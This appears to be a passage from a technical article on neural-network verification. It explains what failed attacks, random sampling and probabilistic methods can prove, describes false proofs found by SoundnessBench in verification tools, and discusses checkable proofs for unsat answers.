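Depending on the method, a search that finds no counterexample can show almost nothing or prove that the property holds. Uniform random sampling at least supports an exact statement.

### Random samples

Suppose counterexamples fill a share p of the region. Then N independent uniform samples all miss them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). This bound falls to 5% when pN = ln 20, or about 3, so if p were 3/N or more, all N samples would miss with a probability of at most 5%. A tester whose samples all miss can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/N. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/N.

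In the example network, f(x) = 0.2 + x − 11·ReLU(x − 0.7) + 20·ReLU(x − 0.8), counterexamples fill 2% of the region. The probability that 150 samples all miss them is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 4.8%. A tester whose samples all missed would conclude that the share is below 3/150 = 2%, which is narrowly wrong because the share is exactly 2%. A 95% rule can lead to errors of this kind up to one time in 20.

The rule is the same for any network and any number of inputs, but it limits only the volume of the violating region. If the example network's constant were 0.3 instead of 0.2, its only counterexample would be x = 0.8, a single point with no volume, which random sampling would almost never find.

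When a network has many inputs, even a large region of violations fills a tiny fraction of the space searched. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so a region that spans a tenth of each input's range fills 1/100,000 of that space, and a tester needs about 300,000 random samples for a 95% chance of hitting it. For safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, the tester needs about 3 × 10³⁰ samples.

Testers can also draw samples from the situations the system will meet in use, and the same formula then gives an upper bound on the failure rate in those situations. For example, 1.5 million independent simulated flights without a failure would put the rate below two in a million, provided the simulator matches real traffic. The bound does not hold if an attacker chooses the input.

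### Failed attacks

A gradient-based attack also tries many inputs, but they aren't independent samples. Ten runs of 100 steps on the example network compute the output about 1,000 times. Every run that starts below 0.7 moves toward x = 0, so all ten runs fail 2.8% of the time, even with well-chosen steps. With 1,000 independent samples, the chance of missing every counterexample is about 2 in a billion. So when the attack finds no counterexample, we can't conclude that the violating share is below 0.3%, as we would with 1,000 random samples.

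Only the starting points count towards the 3/N rule, and only if the attack samples them uniformly at random and checks them. If an attack with 60 such starts fails, then with 95% confidence less than 5% of inputs violate the property, however many steps the attack takes from each start. An attack that always starts from the centre gives no such limit.

We can still calculate how often a property was true when an attack failed. The table gives these rates for SuperSimple's PGD attack in the 2026 competition, using the results that Ladner and colleagues report, and for the single-start attack on robot controllers described earlier.

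| Test | Attack found nothing | Property true |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 418 | 418 (100%) |
| MalBeWare | 121 | 121 (100%) |
| ACAS Xu | 148 | 139 (94%) |
| Robot controllers | 919 | 214 (23%) |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 14 or 15 (about 24%) |

The percentages depend on how many of the properties were false and how hard their counterexamples were to find. Nobody knows either of these things for a new network, so a good record on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

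### Answers that are only probable

Two competition tools, NNV and n2v, include a method based on conformal inference, which uses a set of samples to give a probabilistic guarantee about the next one. In the simplest version, a tester draws 999 random inputs and records the lowest margin. The margin of the next random input is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it falls below the recorded value is at most 1 in 1,000. This reasoning requires no knowledge of the network.

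If the recorded margin is positive, a random input is very unlikely to be a counterexample, but one may still exist. For instance, when the example network's constant is 0.3, the guarantee is correct even though the property is false. NNV's developers write that the method scales better to large networks and inputs but offers "only probabilistic guarantees".

The competition results don't show which of the two tools' unsat answers relied on this method. NNV's other methods run only on CPUs, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easy proofs, so this method may have contributed to NNV's 93 unsat answers on CIFAR-100, slightly more than PyRAT's 88.

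SobolBox's unsat answers are well-informed guesses that aren't guaranteed to be correct, and its developer calls them unsound. Even so, 204 of its unsat answers in the regular track counted as correct, and at most two were wrong. Under the scoring rules, a wrong answer loses as many points as 15 correct ones earn, so guessing unsat raises the score on average if more than 93.75% of the guesses are right.

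An answer can also count as correct because nobody can refute it. The cGAN benchmark has 21 properties, of which the other tools proved eight and refuted twelve. SobolBox received credit for nine unsat answers, so one of them was for the property that no other tool could decide.

### When a grid amounts to a proof

Testing becomes proof if we know how fast the margin can change. Suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance, and a tester checks points a distance s apart. Every input is then within s/2 of a tested point, so

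h(x) ≥ (lowest margin on the grid) − L·s/2

If the right-hand side is positive, the property holds everywhere in the region.

With the constant 0.4, the example network has a lowest output of 0.1, so the property is true. Its steepest slope is 10. Testing 101 points spaced 0.01 apart gives a lowest tested output of 0.1 and a bound of 0.1 − 10·0.005 = 0.05, which proves the property. In the original network, the inputs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 all gave positive outputs, but the bound is 0.2 − 10·0.125 = −1.05, so these tests don't prove the property.

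The value of L also needs a proof. The steepest slope among the tested points isn't enough, because the network could be steeper between them. We can get a safe value from the weights. Each ReLU contributes either nothing or its full weight to the slope, so the slope of the example network lies between 1 − 11 = −10 and 1 + 20 = 21. With L = 21, the grid of 101 points is slightly too coarse, but a grid of 201 points is enough. For a deep network, we can get a safe value by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a change, but the result is usually far too large because the layers rarely all reach their maximum at once.

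The points don't have to be evenly spaced. An input with margin h rules out counterexamples within a distance of h/L, so points with larger margins can be farther apart. With L = 10, seven points prove the property: 0.04, 0.13, 0.24, 0.38, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9. The output at 0.7 is 1.1, which rules out counterexamples between 0.59 and 0.81, including at 0.8, where the output is lowest.

The number of grid points to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For the network that averages f over d inputs, again with the constant 0.4, a spacing of 0.01 is enough for any d, but the grid has 101ᵈ points.

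| Inputs | Grid points | Time at a billion points per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | under a microsecond |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 11 seconds |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 3,500 years |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10²³ years |

Branch and bound on the inputs refines the same idea by computing a separate bound for each box from the network's weights, instead of using one value of L everywhere. This often lets it settle large boxes at once.

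### False proofs from complete tools

When a complete tool returns unsat, no input is a counterexample, provided the tool's code is correct. Zhou and colleagues tested tools for correctness with SoundnessBench, which includes cases with planted counterexamples. Any unsat answer on those cases is a false proof, and they found false proofs from three tools.

| Networks | Planted cases | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou (2023 version) |
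|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 20 | 10 or 7 | 10 or 4 | 0 |
| Tanh, larger input | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformers | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for splitting on neurons and the second for splitting on inputs.

The average-pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the average inside it. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so that neighbouring windows never overlapped. When a network used a different step, the bounds were for the wrong calculation, and the library gave no warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's quadratic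 programming engine.

The two tools made the same mistake on the same networks because they share a library, auto_LiRPA, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA. A matching answer from a tool with its own code for computing bounds is better evidence.

None of the tools produced a false proof on the 137 planted cases in fully connected networks and ordinary convolutional ReLU networks. The leading tools also received few penalties in 2026. α,β-CROWN received one, alongside 1,982 unsat answers that counted as correct, and Vibecheck and PyRAT received none. However, the organisers normally penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so these counts can miss errors on hard problems.

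Passing SoundnessBench doesn't show that a tool is sound either. Zhou and colleagues put errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how serious an error had to be before the benchmark exposed it. When the tools discarded a random share of the new cases at each round of branch and bound, no false proof appeared until that share reached 38% to 45%, depending on the network. When the tools instead shrank the input region and the bounds on the neurons, the benchmark exposed the error only once the reduction reached 26% to 50%. A likely reason is that a broken tool often runs out of time before it completes a false proof.

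### The vision-transformer benchmark

An unsat answer that nobody can check may be unsound. In the 2023 competition, for example, no participant found a counterexample to any property in the vision-transformer benchmark, and Marabou reported proofs for all of them. According to Zhou and colleagues, this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties.

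| Tool | Reported proofs |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points and no penalty. A program that printed "unsat" without reading the network would have scored the same.

ACT's answers could all be correct. The benchmark leaves out images for which PGD found a counterexample, so most of the remaining properties are probably true. But ACT may not have proved them. On CIFAR-100 it completed 35 proofs, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and on SAT ReLU it completed one of 50. ACT could have an unusually good method for transformers, but the team's description doesn't include one.

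The distribution shift benchmark, whose networks contain sigmoid activations as well as ReLUs, adds to the doubt. ACT proved all 64 true properties but received penalties on seven of the eight false ones. If those penalties were for false proofs, ACT returned unsat on 71 of 72 properties, much as it did on the vision transformers. But the penalties could also be for invalid counterexamples.

A simple test would be to run ACT on the original SoundnessBench, which includes two small vision transformers with 20 planted counterexamples. These are the same networks on which Marabou was found to be unsound. ACT did not enter the competition's version, which contains no transformers. If ACT returned unsat on the planted cases, its 200 proofs would lose most of their value. If it didn't, they would be more credible but still unconfirmed.

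### Catching errors without a rival's counterexample

Benchmarks with known answers let organisers detect a false proof even if no tool finds the counterexample. Edoardo Manino built one, SAT ReLU, to test verifiers for bugs. It provides known answers on a larger scale than SoundnessBench's vision transformers, with 50 logic puzzles that have a solution and 50 that don't. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using such answers as the ground truth in future competitions.

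A consistency test looks for errors inside the tool by running the network on sample inputs and checking that every neuron's value lies within the bounds the tool computed. Suppose a bug makes the tool compute an upper bound of 0.2 for neuron a = ReLU(x − 0.7) in the example network. Running the network on x = 0.95 gives a = 0.25, which exposes the bug whether or not the property is true. A similar test on an average-pooling layer would probably have revealed the error in auto_LiRPA.

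But if the same bug set the limit at 0.299 when the true maximum is 0.3, only inputs above 0.999 would reveal it, and a random sample has a 0.1% chance of being in that range. The test also can't detect a solver that computes correct bounds but skips a case. ACT includes a consistency test of this kind, but Ladner and colleagues don't say whether the team used it on the vision transformers.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

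The strongest evidence for unsat is a proof checked by a separate program. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verification tools return a counterexample with sat but currently give no evidence for unsat, even though the tools have more than 20,000 lines of code.

The example network with the constant 0.4 has a proof short enough to write out. Let a and b be the outputs of the two ReLUs, so f = 0.4 + x − 11a + 20b. The proof splits on neuron a.

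1. If a is off, then a = 0 and f = 0.4 + x + 20b. Neither x nor b is negative, so f is at least 0.4.
2. If a is on, then a = x − 0.7 and f = 8.1 − 10x + 20b. The ReLU also guarantees b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.8. Multiplying each inequality by 10 and adding them gives 20b ≥ 10x − 8, so f is at least 0.1.

The solver has to find the split and the two multipliers of 10, while the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and redo the sums. If a faulty solver produced the same proof for the original network, with the constant 0.2, the second case would give only f ≥ −0.1. That bound doesn't rule out a counterexample, so the checker would reject the proof.

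Marabou's proofs work the same way on a larger scale. The checker goes through a tree of cases and computes a linear combination of the network's equations at each leaf. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* notes that this requires no division, which makes it less prone to numerical error than solving. If rounding caused the solver to report unsat wrongly, the check fails at a leaf and the user gets a warning.

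However, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) gives two reasons why producing proofs slows or limits a solver: the proofs take up a lot of memory, and the solver has to switch off optimisations that the proof format doesn't support. By removing unnecessary steps, Isac and colleagues reduced the size of proofs by 37% to 82% on average, and the time needed to check them by 30% to 88%.

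A checker can also have bugs, though it is much simpler than a solver. Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes an alternative written in Imandra, a language that can also be used to formally prove the checker sound.

Even a perfect checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the equations it receives. If the solver misread the network file, as auto_LiRPA misread average pooling, the proof may be valid for the wrong network unless the checker builds the equations itself. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

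Few tools produce proofs yet. The scheme above relies on each ReLU being linear once its state is fixed, so a proof for a vision transformer would also have to justify the bounds on softmax and on products of two variables. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to require proofs for unsat answers.
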